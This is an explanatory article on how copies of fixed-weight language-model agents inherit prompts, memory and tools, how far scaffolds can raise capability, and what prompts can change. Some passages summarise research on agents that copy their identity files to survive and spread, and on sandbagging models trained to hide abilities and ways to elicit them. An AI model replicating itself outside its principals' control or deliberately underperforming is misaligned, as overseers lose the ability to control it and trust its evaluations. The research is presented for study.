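# What copies of a language-model agent can inherit, and the ceiling set by fixed weights

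## An agent as fixed weights plus files, and what a copy receives

A language-model agent is a program that uses a trained language model to choose actions. The model produces text, the program turns some of that text into an action (sending an email, running a command, editing a file), and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Two agents that use the same model often differ only in a handful of text files. Anyone who copies those files and starts a second instance of the program with them has a second agent with the same character and notes.

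If copies of an agent differ, a population of them might improve over generations of copying and selection, as a biological population can, even while the underlying language model stays the same. Whether it can depends on what a copy receives from its parent and on how much those inherited files can change what the model does.

### Weights, context window and scaffold

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short recipe for computing with them. Training sets the weights, which normally don't change afterwards. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A sampling routine draws one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The model can take into account only what is in its weights or in this text, called the context window, which has a maximum length.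 Nothing else carries over from one run to the next, which is why *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, calls the model a "stateless inference engine".

An agent that works for days therefore needs storage outside the model, and code that decides what to put back into the window each time. This surrounding machinery is the scaffold; many engineers say "harness". Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair,

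A = (θ, Σ),

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, and they divide the scaffold into four parts,

Σ = (p, m, T, g),

for prompt, memory, tools and control logic. What the agent does at a given moment also depends on X, the passing state of the current run: the conversation so far, half-finished plans, the model's cached intermediate results. Together they give the probability of each action a, which one can write π(a | X; θ, Σ). Durability separates Σ from X. The agent typically discards or resets X when a task ends, while θ and Σ carry over to the next one.

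OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, shows what the four parts look like on disk. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a description by a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, lists files that fit the notation fairly well.

| Part of the scaffold | Symbol | In an OpenClaw agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | p | SOUL.md (personality, values, style) and AGENTS.md (operating rules) |
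| Memory | m | MEMORY.md (curated long-term notes) and a dated log for each day |
| Tools | T | skills such as email or a browser, each with a SKILL.md, and TOOLS.md for notes on the local set-up |
| Control logic | g | the framework's program code, including a timer that wakes the agent about every half hour |

The framework inserts AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md into the context window at every turn. The model opens MEMORY.md and the daily logs because an instruction in AGENTS.md tells it to. Deleting one line from AGENTS.md could therefore keep the model from using the memory file at all, although the file would still be on the disk and every copy would still receive it. The parts are also less distinct than the table suggests, and the symbol shows where a change is stored but little about what the change is. Ren and colleagues point out that an agent that has worked out how to do a job can store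 the procedure as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry or a piece of control code.

### What counts as heritable

A part of an agent is a heritable channel if copies receive it from their parent, it can differ between copies, and a difference in it changes what a copy does. Evolution by natural selection requires more than this. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), an artificial-life study, gives the usual requirements as reproduction, heritable variation, and differences in reproductive success. The three conditions define heritable variation for a system made of files. They also direct attention beyond the model. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) similarly recommends to regulators a risk assessment that would examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model's own capabilities.

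Suppose a user spends an hour getting an agent to write shorter emails, and the agent does so for the rest of the conversation. That conversation is unique and changes the agent's behaviour, but it belongs to X. A copy made from the agent's files the next morning starts without it, so the conversation fails the first condition.

If the agent writes the same lesson into MEMORY.md, the lesson meets all three conditions. Bau Lab's rule is, "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." But a note that is never loaded into the context window has no effect, even though copies receive it and it can vary.

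Copies of an agent ordinarily start with fresh random seeds. A seed is the starting value from which a computer generates the random numbers used to sample words. With another seed, the same agent on the same task may pick a different word early on and produce a very different result. Saving the seed in a settings file and copying the file would do little to pass on good behaviour, because the random numbers that led to a good choice on one text will pick unrelated words on another. The seed has no steady effect on behaviour, so selection would have no trait to keep. Chance can still produce variation that copies inherit, if the agent saves the result of a lucky choice in a file that is copied. Chance can also make one copy outperform its sibling on a given day with no heritable difference between them.

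### Why the weight file contributes no variation

An exact copy of a weight file contains the same numbers as the original, so a parent model and all its descendants compute the same probabilities from the same text. Hintze concludes that a model that reproduces by copying its own file replicates but cannot evolve.

Fixed weights don't normally provide new variation. If a population starts with agents on two different base models, selection on weights could shift it towards the better one, but once the shift is complete, no variation in weights remains. A damaged file could in principle introduce a change, but copying software can catch the damage by comparing checksums, short fingerprints of the file before and after copying. Hintze tested some other ways for a model to reproduce, in which small models train their offspring or alter their own weights, but an agent on fixed weights uses none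 of them. Any evolution in its lineage therefore has to happen through its other files.

### Copies with and without their own weights

A copy can run on its own weights if it has the full weight file and a machine able to run the model. It can also call a provider's model, in which case the weights stay on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The copy sends the contents of its context window to those servers and receives text back.

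In March 2026, the pseudonymous AI safety researcher eggsyntax described the provider-dependent kind in *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The title refers to agents that copy their identity files but not the model. eggsyntax later credited RepliBench, a 2025 test suite from the UK AI Security Institute, with describing this case earlier. The RepliBench term for it is "API only"; an API is the interface through which a program calls a provider's model.

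Copying an agent's weights takes far more data than copying its files. eggsyntax estimates that the files that make a particular OpenClaw agent unique total about 50 KB, or roughly eight thousand words of English. Assuming 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, the weights take up one terabyte, about 20 million times as much. Both sizes are rough. The 50 KB excludes the framework's own code, which is public and common to all OpenClaw agents, and an agent with a long history would have more data in its files. eggsyntax allows a megabyte for such an agent, which is still only a millionth of the size of the weights. If an agent has modified its framework code, its copy inherits the changes only if it receives the modified version rather than a fresh public one.

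Even at fifty kilobytes, or 400,000 bits, there are far more possible files than any population could try. If inheritance through files has a limit, it more likely lies in what a fixed model can do with the text.

The two kinds of copy differ in one channel, the low-rank fine-tune. This is a small trained addition to the weights, stored in a separate file called an adapter, which whoever runs the base model must combine with the model's own weights. An agent that runs its own weights can pass an adapter to a copy like any other file. An agent that calls a provider's model could also copy the file, but the copy couldn't use it because it has no access to the model's weights. (Where a provider fine-tunes a model for a customer and hosts the result, a copy inherits at most the name under which to request it, and perhaps the right to do so.) A commenter under *Personality Self-Replicators* made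 much the same point, that such an agent can rewrite its prompt at will but probably can't do any useful fine-tuning, because the most capable models, which it has reason to use, belong to someone else. Ren and colleagues count fine-tuning as a change to θ, but here it is more convenient to keep θ for the base model's unchanged weights and treat the adapter as a fifth channel beside prompt, memory, tools and control code.

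The same commenter observed that these agents can switch models almost as easily as they can switch prompts. The model's name is a line in a settings file, so a lineage could "improve" by changing that line to call a better model. The gain would come from different weights, so a fair test of what the files can do has to hold that line constant. A provider can also replace the model behind a name, which changes every agent that uses that name at once, without any inheritance.

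### Kinds of change and kinds of inheritance

A change to a file is blind if it happens regardless of whether it will help, such as a random edit to a setting or the loss of a sentence when a program shortens a log. It is directed if a model or a person proposes it in response to what went wrong. Selection happens afterwards, as variants that leave more copies, for whatever reason, make up more of the next generation.

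eggsyntax uses "mutation" for both sorts of change, and gives as an example a model that simply appends something to its personality files. That can be anything from a considered correction to a stray remark. Commenters on the post expected directed change to matter a good deal, since a model can make large, deliberate revisions where a genome moves by small random steps.

Under Darwinian inheritance, a copy gets only what its parent started with, apart from copying errors. Under Lamarckian inheritance, it also gets what the parent acquired while running. Inheritance is Lamarckian by default for an agent made of files, because copying MEMORY.md copies whatever the parent has written there, sound or not. For Darwinian inheritance, someone would have to keep the original files and copy from those. These acquired changes need not be directed or beneficial.

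How much the mode of inheritance matters is something Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, worked out for a deliberately simple population. Each individual takes one of two actions, and only those who took the right one for that generation have offspring. If the first action is right with probability s, and a lineage takes it with probability f, the lineage grows fastest when f equals s. At any other value it loses, in expected logarithmic growth per generation,

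s ln(s/f) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − f)).

If s = 0.8 and a population is stuck at f = 0.5, the formula gives a loss of about 0.19. A lineage with the ideal f = 0.8 then needs about 36 generations, on average, to match the rest in number if it starts as one individual in a thousand, and about 72 if it starts as one in a million. If no individual starts with the ideal value, selection alone never produces it. Lamarckian inheritance doesn't depend on the starting population in this way, because every individual moves its own f towards s and passes the result on. Lo and Zhao add a third mechanism, agent-directed evolution, in which individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. This is the fastest of the three when learning is effective enough. If the evaluation rewards the wrong behaviour, it also converges on that behaviour fastest.

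This theorem applies to agents with a single adjustable number, so it can't be used to estimate generation counts for real agents. But it does explain why some biologists and AI researchers worry about the Lamarckian case. In a statement on a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, the Hungarian research network HUN-REN stresses that evolvable AI will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

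Inheriting more is not always better, though. *EvoPool* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents build up a pool of automatic annotators for text. In the default version, called Darwinian, every agent starts from scratch each generation and only the pool carries over. On ChemProt, a collection of texts about chemicals and proteins, that version scored 0.583 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. A version whose agents also kept written reflections scored 0.569. One with a full memory, which included verified rules, hard examples and a count of how many generations in a row each category of text had stayed below a threshold, scored 0.543. *EvoPool* attributes the lower scores to redundancy, since selection on the pool already supplied the feedback and the extra memory mostly repeated it. The comparison used only one dataset and one small model, gpt-4o-mini, and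 the gap between the first two scores may well be noise.

### The claim about limits

eggsyntax expects mutation and selection to make agents more capable of surviving and spreading, but only "within boundaries set by the capability levels of the underlying model or models". There are two assertions in this: that selection on files can improve an agent, and that the base model limits how far the improvement goes. The post does not argue for either at length. Its author knew of no good analysis, as of March 2026, that compared the capability and reliability of such agents with those of the models they run on.

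Ren and colleagues write that an agent's capabilities remain bounded by its fixed initial setup, but they are describing an agent whose scaffold Σ is also fixed and which adapts only through the temporary state X. That bound no longer applies once Σ can change, so it does not establish a ceiling set by the weights θ alone. The same survey holds that scaffold changes can substantially alter an agent's behaviour and problem-solving strategies. Experiments have yet to settle where the limit lies when θ is fixed and Σ can change.

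The claim also depends on eggsyntax's brief remark that these agents "can also mutate quite freely and still function." In a reply to a commenter, eggsyntax was more careful, saying that the seriousness of the problem depends partly on how successful the average mutation is relative to its parent. If most changes are harmless, a lineage can accumulate many of them and occasionally find a useful one, but if most do damage, it may never approach any limit set by its model.

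## What it means to go beyond the base model

Whether an agent has gone beyond its base model depends on how we test the base model. The base model's score varies with the prompt, the number of attempts it gets and the way an answer is picked from them, so an agent can beat its base model under one set of choices and lose to it under another.

### Reliability and coverage

Suppose an agent makes k attempts at each of N tasks, and write Yₙᵢ = 1 if attempt i at task n succeeds and 0 if it fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, define

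reliability = (1/Nk) Σₙ Σᵢ Yₙᵢ

coverage = (1/N) Σₙ maxᵢ Yₙᵢ.

Reliability is the average share of attempts that succeed. Coverage, which most papers write as pass@k, is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts are independent and the agent solves task n with probability pₙ on each attempt, the expected reliability is the average of pₙ over the tasks, whatever k is. The expected coverage is the average of 1 − (1 − pₙ)ᵏ, which grows with k.

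Some benchmarks define "reliability" more strictly, as the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed (pass^k). The coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses this definition, and its model scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. Here, "reliability" always means the average success rate across attempts.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be much larger over more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports twenty attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved all but 31 of the tasks (93.89%) at least once, but its estimated pass^20 was 17.60%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with a 58.31% success rate, but second on pass^20, with 46.89%.

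### A hundred tasks

A model with a plain prompt might always solve 40 of a hundred tasks, solve another 30 one time in ten, and never solve the last 30. One attempt at each task gives 40 + 30 × 0.1 = 43 successes on average. With fifty attempts at each, the chance of failing a given one-in-ten task every time is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) averages 69.8%. More attempts bring coverage closer to 70% but never past it, because the model never solves the last 30 tasks.

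Coverage of 70% yields 70 correct answers only if something can pick out a correct attempt from the fifty. A perfect checker can do this, but a majority vote may fail, because the right answer turns up only about five times in fifty and wins only if no single wrong answer turns up more often. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found that voting and learned scoring stopped improving after several hundred samples.

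Now give the same model two different scaffolds, one that makes it steadier and one that opens up new tasks.

| Set-up | Reliability | Coverage at 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 43% | 69.8% |
| Steadier: the one-in-ten tasks now succeed nine times in ten | 67% | 70% |
| New tasks: ten of the last 30 now always succeed | 53% | 79.8% |

A single run of the steadier scaffold scores 24 points higher than one plain attempt by the base model, but about three points lower than fifty plain attempts with a perfect checker. The other scaffold is less reliable, but it is the only one that solves any task the plain prompt never solved. Reliability and coverage also moved in opposite directions in four of the sixteen lineages of real agents that Wang and colleagues examined.

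Which comparison is fair depends mostly on how much compute each method uses. A scaffold that calls the model fifty times per task should at least have to beat fifty plain attempts. Even with that comparison, it is hard to show that the base model can never solve a task. An agent with a 6% chance of solving a task will fail fifty times in a row about one time in twenty, so a scaffold that seems to make a new task solvable may only have made a rare success common. Coverage can also overstate a model's ability. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gets nearly every question right at least once in fifty attempts.

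The most demanding comparison is with the best result the same weights could give under any scaffold. If R(θ, Σ) is the reliability of weights θ with scaffold Σ, this best result is the maximum of R(θ, Σ) over all Σ. No agent with those weights can exceed the maximum, because it is taken over a set that includes the agent's own scaffold. "Better than the base model" is then false by definition, and the open questions are how high the maximum is and which scaffolds count.

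If a model were credited with everything it could do with any possible file, a file containing all the answers would give any model a perfect score. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem with prompts. It defines a model as having a capability if the model shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. If the task is to translate single French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary isn't. That line is harder to draw for an agent, whose files normally contain all sorts of useful things, so it helps to ask where a gain comes from.

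### Four sources of gain

An agent whose model weights are fixed can improve by using the model's existing abilities more consistently, doing more computation on each task, drawing on outside information, or relying on work done by another system.

When a model uses its existing abilities more steadily, its reliability rises but its coverage changes little. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared agent scaffolds with a single pass on 17 engineering-simulation tasks, and most of the gains came from models getting better at tasks they had already solved some of the time. *TRACE* (2026) calls the gap between pass@k and pass^k "latent competence", ability that a model has but can't apply dependably. A scaffold doesn't necessarily close this gap. The simplest agent scaffold in the engineering study raised pass@3 for all six models but pass^3 for only four.

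More computation can simply mean more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, drawing up to 250 solutions per problem from one coding model raised the share of problems solved at least once from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. With luck, the model could have produced any of those solutions on its first try. A scaffold that feeds the results of some calls into others can do more, as *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows with a path-finding problem. The task is to decide whether any path leads from a start to a goal through a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The model can answer only whether an arrow runs from one given point to another. The scaffold always gets the right answer by keeping a list of the points it has reached, using the model to find the arrows leading out of each,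 and adding the new points until it finds the goal or has none left to check. A transformer (the usual design of language model) with a fixed number of layers can't answer every such problem correctly in a single pass, even after a short chain of written reasoning, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The proof doesn't rule out that a model could match the scaffold by reasoning at length. Gai and colleagues found that models trained to write out enough steps of modular arithmetic matched a scaffold and then overtook it. So the scaffold goes beyond one short pass of the model, but not necessarily beyond everything the model could compute by writing at length. They also tested a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. A scaffold that arranged 85 calls in a tree, with some calls proposing solutions and others merging them, reached 43.6%. When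 they fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of the scaffold and let it answer in one pass, it levelled off near 36%. Fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion closed the gap.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) introduces PASS@(k,T) to separate the effect of outside information from that of extra attempts. It is the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows T rounds of interaction with an environment such as a search engine. At T = 0 the model has only its weights. If the score rises with T and no number of extra attempts at T = 0 would have matched it, the environment supplied something the model lacked. The separation isn't perfect, because every round also gives the model another chance to compute. A perfect checker is also an outside source, since picking the right one of fifty candidates takes up to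 log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information about the answer. The 70% in the hundred-task example therefore didn't come from computation alone.

Another system can do part of the work in advance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The test had 3,900 questions about what characters believe and want, and the models writing the scaffolds were given a separate sample of 195 questions with answers. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 with a plain prompt and 0.912 with the best scaffold, which the stronger GPT-5.5 wrote. Scaffolds tended to score higher when ordinary program code answered more of the questions (a correlation of 0.72). In one scaffold, code and fixed rules answered all of the questions and scored 0.879, which a results table would list as GPT-5.4-mini's score even though the model contributed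 nothing to the answers.

### Four hard cases

A calculator is the simplest kind of help from another system. The model has to notice that a sum is needed and write it correctly, and the tool does the arithmetic. The agent becomes more capable because it now gets right any sum the model can set up, but the model itself hasn't improved and still makes the same mistakes without the tool. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that could call a calculator and four other tools and outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on mathematics benchmarks. Toolformer's weights were not fixed, though, because its developers had to fine-tune it to use the tools.

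A stored answer sheet makes neither the agent nor the model more capable at the skill in question. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* when they fine-tuned models on a single winning game of noughts and crosses. The opponent program always replied in the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen, and most of the models ended up winning nearly 100% of their games. Here the answer sheet was in the weights, but a note in a memory file could list the same moves. Changing the questions exposes an answer sheet, so the stored moves would soon be useless against an opponent that varied its play. An answer sheet can still make an agent more useful if the job consists of the same dozen questions every day.

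The program that an agent wrote last week is harder to classify. If it works on new inputs, the agent is more capable, even though the model hasn't changed. But the program is also the model's own work. If the model could write it again at the first attempt, storing it saves computation and avoids the occasional bad version. If it took two hundred attempts and a set of tests to get right, the file preserves a rare success, along with whatever the tests revealed. Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write scaffolds for itself, which raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22. That put it above the larger GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt (0.619), though well below what the strongest scaffold writers achieved. The gain came from fixed weights and 195 answered questions, with no help from a better model. This makes it more informative about a lineage on fixed weights than the 0.912 result, which depended on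 GPT-5.5.

Switching an agent's settings file to a stronger model makes the agent more capable, but the gain comes from the new model's weights, and the old model hasn't improved. An agent can get much the same gain by keeping its old model in the settings and installing a tool that passes difficult questions to the stronger one. This gain is easier to miss because the settings file still names the old model. Any test that holds the base model fixed therefore also has to check which models the agent's tools call.

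### Abilities that a prompt fails to show

Elicitation means drawing out an ability that a model already has. One successful prompt proves that the ability exists, provided the prompt doesn't supply it. Failed prompts prove much less, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all and small differences can matter. Greenblatt and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In the hundred-task example, the model might solve some of the last 30 tasks under a different prompt.

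In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training a fairly capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning the model without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single correct demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. One solved exercise can't plausibly teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have uncovered an ability already in the weights.

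Fine-tuning sometimes failed too. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, performance usually stayed well below the level reached with the password. Training on a score for each answer, without demonstrations, still worked if the locked model sometimes gave a good answer. On mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never gave one, so there was little to reward and the skill mostly stayed hidden. Selection on an agent's files has the same weakness, since it can't favour a prompt that no copy has come up with.

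Later experiments mostly confirm the 2024 result but complicate it. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, had one team train models, some of which hid abilities, and had another team try to identify those. Prompting misled the second team, because one model with hidden abilities improved less under their prompts than some models that hid nothing. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration brought out the full performance of both models that were hiding abilities. But it also raised the scores of some models that hid nothing, in one case by ten points on a set of hard science questions. And it raised the score of one of the hiding models by about 35 points on a task where the password added only 13. Light fine-tuning evidently does more than unlock hidden abilities, so a gain from it doesn't show how much a prompt could have brought out.

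*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tests a method that intervenes on the internal activity of eleven such models. It recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely adopted approach. The locks in these experiments may have been weak. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that the skills of earlier password-locked models were easy to recover, and presents new models that are meant to resist both prompting and training. An ability that a model can't reliably use for ordinary reasons, rather than because someone locked it, might be easier or harder to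 recover than the skills of either kind of locked model.

### How large the gains have been

Davidson and colleagues made the best-known early estimate of how much techniques applied after a model's main training can improve it. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C does as well with the improvement as a model trained with C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques in their 2023 survey had gains above 5, and some above 20, while any fine-tuning they required typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

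Some of those techniques changed the weights. Among those that didn't, adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved results on one language benchmark as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would, though the gain was smaller on others. Asking the model to reason step by step matched a more than 9-fold increase on many benchmarks, at ten times the running cost. An agent scaffold called LATS matched a more than 10-fold increase on a programming test, at about eighty times the running cost. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. They also warned that a technique that matches a fivefold increase on one benchmark is less useful overall than actually training with five times the compute, since most of these improvements help only with certain kinds of task.

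Later studies have mostly held the model fixed, changed the scaffold and reported the change in score. In software repair results collected by the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. *Beyond the Model* (2026) likewise finds that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds over a minimal one generally shrinks as models improve, though not smoothly in every model family.

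The choice of scaffold can matter very little for success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7% and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites another comparison, in which five scaffolds around one model differed by 4.9 points and twelve models in one scaffold by 16.8. Studies of this type run each combination only once or twice, so some of the 4.9 points may be chance.

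*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports conflicting figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that a poorly suited scaffold can greatly lower a model's score, while several well-suited ones produce similar scores. None of the spreads measures the improvement over a bare model, which has no scaffold and so can't open the files it is supposed to repair.

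Qian and colleagues did compare scaffolds with a plain prompt, and their results suggest that models gain more when they start with lower scores. With the same five scaffold writers, GPT-5.4-mini improved by an average of 0.262 from a starting score of 0.488, while Gemini-3.5-flash improved by 0.110 from 0.761. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from the one question set where it had started with a low score. Gemini did worse with the scaffold than with the plain prompt in nine of the twenty combinations of scaffold writer and question set.

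## System prompts

A system prompt is the text an agent's framework places at the start of the context window, before the user's messages and tool results. In an OpenClaw agent, it includes AGENTS.md, the file of operating rules. A copy that receives this file starts every run with its parent's instructions, even if thousands of unrelated agents use the same model.

### How an instruction changes behaviour

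Adding a sentence to the prompt changes the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives the example "I didn't enjoy the movie". A model's training data may contain such sentences followed by more of the review, by a label such as "negative sentiment", or by a French translation. Given the sentence alone, the model could continue in any of these ways. If the prompt begins with a request to translate into French, nearly all of the probability moves to the translation.

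The model processes the system prompt again in every run, so a long prompt makes every task more expensive. An instruction in the prompt makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Bau Lab notes that its agents write down hard rules because they may not follow a principle even when they understand it.

### What a prefix can change inside attention

Petrov and colleagues worked out how far such a shift can go. In a transformer, earlier text affects later text through attention. At each position, a unit called an attention head gives a score to every position it can use, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. If sᵢⱼ is the score that position i gives to position j, the weight is

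Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ).

Suppose we now put one extra item, a prefix, in front of the text at position 0. The scores between the other positions stay the same, and the sum in the denominator gains one term, exp(sᵢ₀). The new weights on the text are therefore

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (1 − A′ᵢ₀).

They all shrink by the same factor. If a head gave three words the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the total, the words get 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still counts twice as much as the second. The head's output becomes

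t′ᵢ = (1 − A′ᵢ₀) tᵢ + A′ᵢ₀ v,

where tᵢ is the output without the prefix and v is a vector that depends only on the prefix. So the prefix moves the output towards a fixed vector, and the text affects only how far. A longer prefix supplies more such vectors and can move the output in more directions. Fine-tuning can do something that no prefix can do here, which is to change the scores and so make the head favour different words.

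The same algebra applies to soft prompting, which replaces the prompt's tokens with trained vectors that need not correspond to any word, and to prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer. A prefix can reproduce the effect of any text prompt of the same length, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts. But prefixes can have many effects that text prompts of the same length can't. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a one-token prompt can select at most V behaviours, but there are Vⱽ ways to assign an output token to each possible input token.

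Petrov and colleagues tested this in practice on small transformers that they trained from scratch on lists of digits. They then trained a prefix for another task without changing the weights.

| What the model had learned | Further task | Accuracy with a trained prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| Sort up, sort down, add 1, add 2 | Any one of these four | 90–98% |
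| The same four | Sort up, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four | Replace each digit by the number of times it occurs | 1% |

Fine-tuning all the weights of the first model raised its accuracy at sorting in descending order to 85%. The prefix failed because the model's single head had learned to attend first to the smallest digits, and a prefix can't reverse that. The second model already had heads suited to all four tasks. It probably computed the four answers in parallel, and the prefix selected which one came out. Sorting and then adding 1 was new to the third model, but it had learned both parts, whereas counting needed something it had never learned. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the prefix's failure at counting, because a low-rank fine-tune with exactly as many reached 92%.

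### Results that qualify the theory

The rule that all the weights shrink together applies within a single layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a prefix at a lower layer changes the inputs from which higher layers compute their scores. Petrov and colleagues had already derived this effect and found it weaker than what fine-tuning can do. They described prefix-tuning as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in the workshop abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, but changed this to "potentially less expressive" in the April 2024 version.

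In large models the effect across layers is considerable. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes change the attention patterns of modern language models but still perform worse than low-rank fine-tunes. They attribute the weaker performance to the requirement that attention weights add up to 1. A long prefix leaves little weight for the input, while a short prefix loses its influence when the input is long.

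*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves similar results for ordinary text prompts. When the answer is long enough compared with the prompt, the prompt makes almost no difference to the model's average error per token. When the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to every question that has the same length and the same last token. A prompt whose length stays in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems, at least for some models and tasks. The theorems describe what happens as texts grow, but don't give the lengths at which these problems begin. They also concern how well the model reproduces one particular answer. An agent repairing a program can succeed with many different texts, so it may need much less from its prompt.

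A model's training can also limit what a prompt can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a network trained to predict the tosses of coins whose biases are spread evenly over all values. A prefix of example tosses can prepare it for one coin, because each toss narrows its estimate of the bias. But suppose the next coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. No series of tosses narrows the estimate to two separate values, so no such prefix gives the best predictions. Even a prefix of trained vectors didn't overcome this in the paper's experiments. Changing the weights allows more flexibility. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) also proves that prompts for a single-layer transformer fail on some datasets in which two examples share a token.

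Some proofs show that a prompt can make a fixed model compute anything computable, but they rely on transformers with weights constructed for the purpose. Petrov and colleagues left the question open for models that people actually use, since they had mostly studied toy problems. A large language model can combine its skills in far more ways than a model with only four skills can, and nobody has established how many useful tasks fall outside those combinations.

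### Improving a prompt automatically

Even when a good prompt exists, it can be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt of a given maximum length is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Practical methods search by trial and error, often using a language model to propose changes.

*Promptbreeder* (2023), an early example, evolves a population of prompts together with the instructions that tell the model how to rewrite them. It can also turn the reasoning from an attempt into a new prompt, a step called Lamarckian mutation. The way it evaluates prompts doesn't evolve, so people still decide what counts as a better prompt.

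*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that learns from written accounts of what went wrong.

1. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and divides its example tasks into one set for learning and another for selection.
2. It runs a prompt on a few learning tasks and records the model's reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error messages.
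3. It gives this record and the current prompt to a language model, with a request to work out which instructions caused the failures and to write a revised version.
4. It tries the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If the score hasn't improved, GEPA drops the revision. Otherwise it scores the revision on the whole selection set and keeps it as a candidate.
5. It chooses a candidate to revise next and repeats the process until it has used up its budget. The result is the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

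To choose which candidate to revise, GEPA finds the top scorers on each selection task, removes any that another candidate matches or beats on every task, and draws at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it handles one kind of question that the others get wrong. When an agent uses several prompts for different parts of a job, an optional step combines prompts from separate lines of descent.

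One task was to answer questions that need facts from several documents. The original prompt for the second search only named the input fields and asked for a query. The evolved prompt explained that the first search usually covers only one of the things involved, and told the model to search for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

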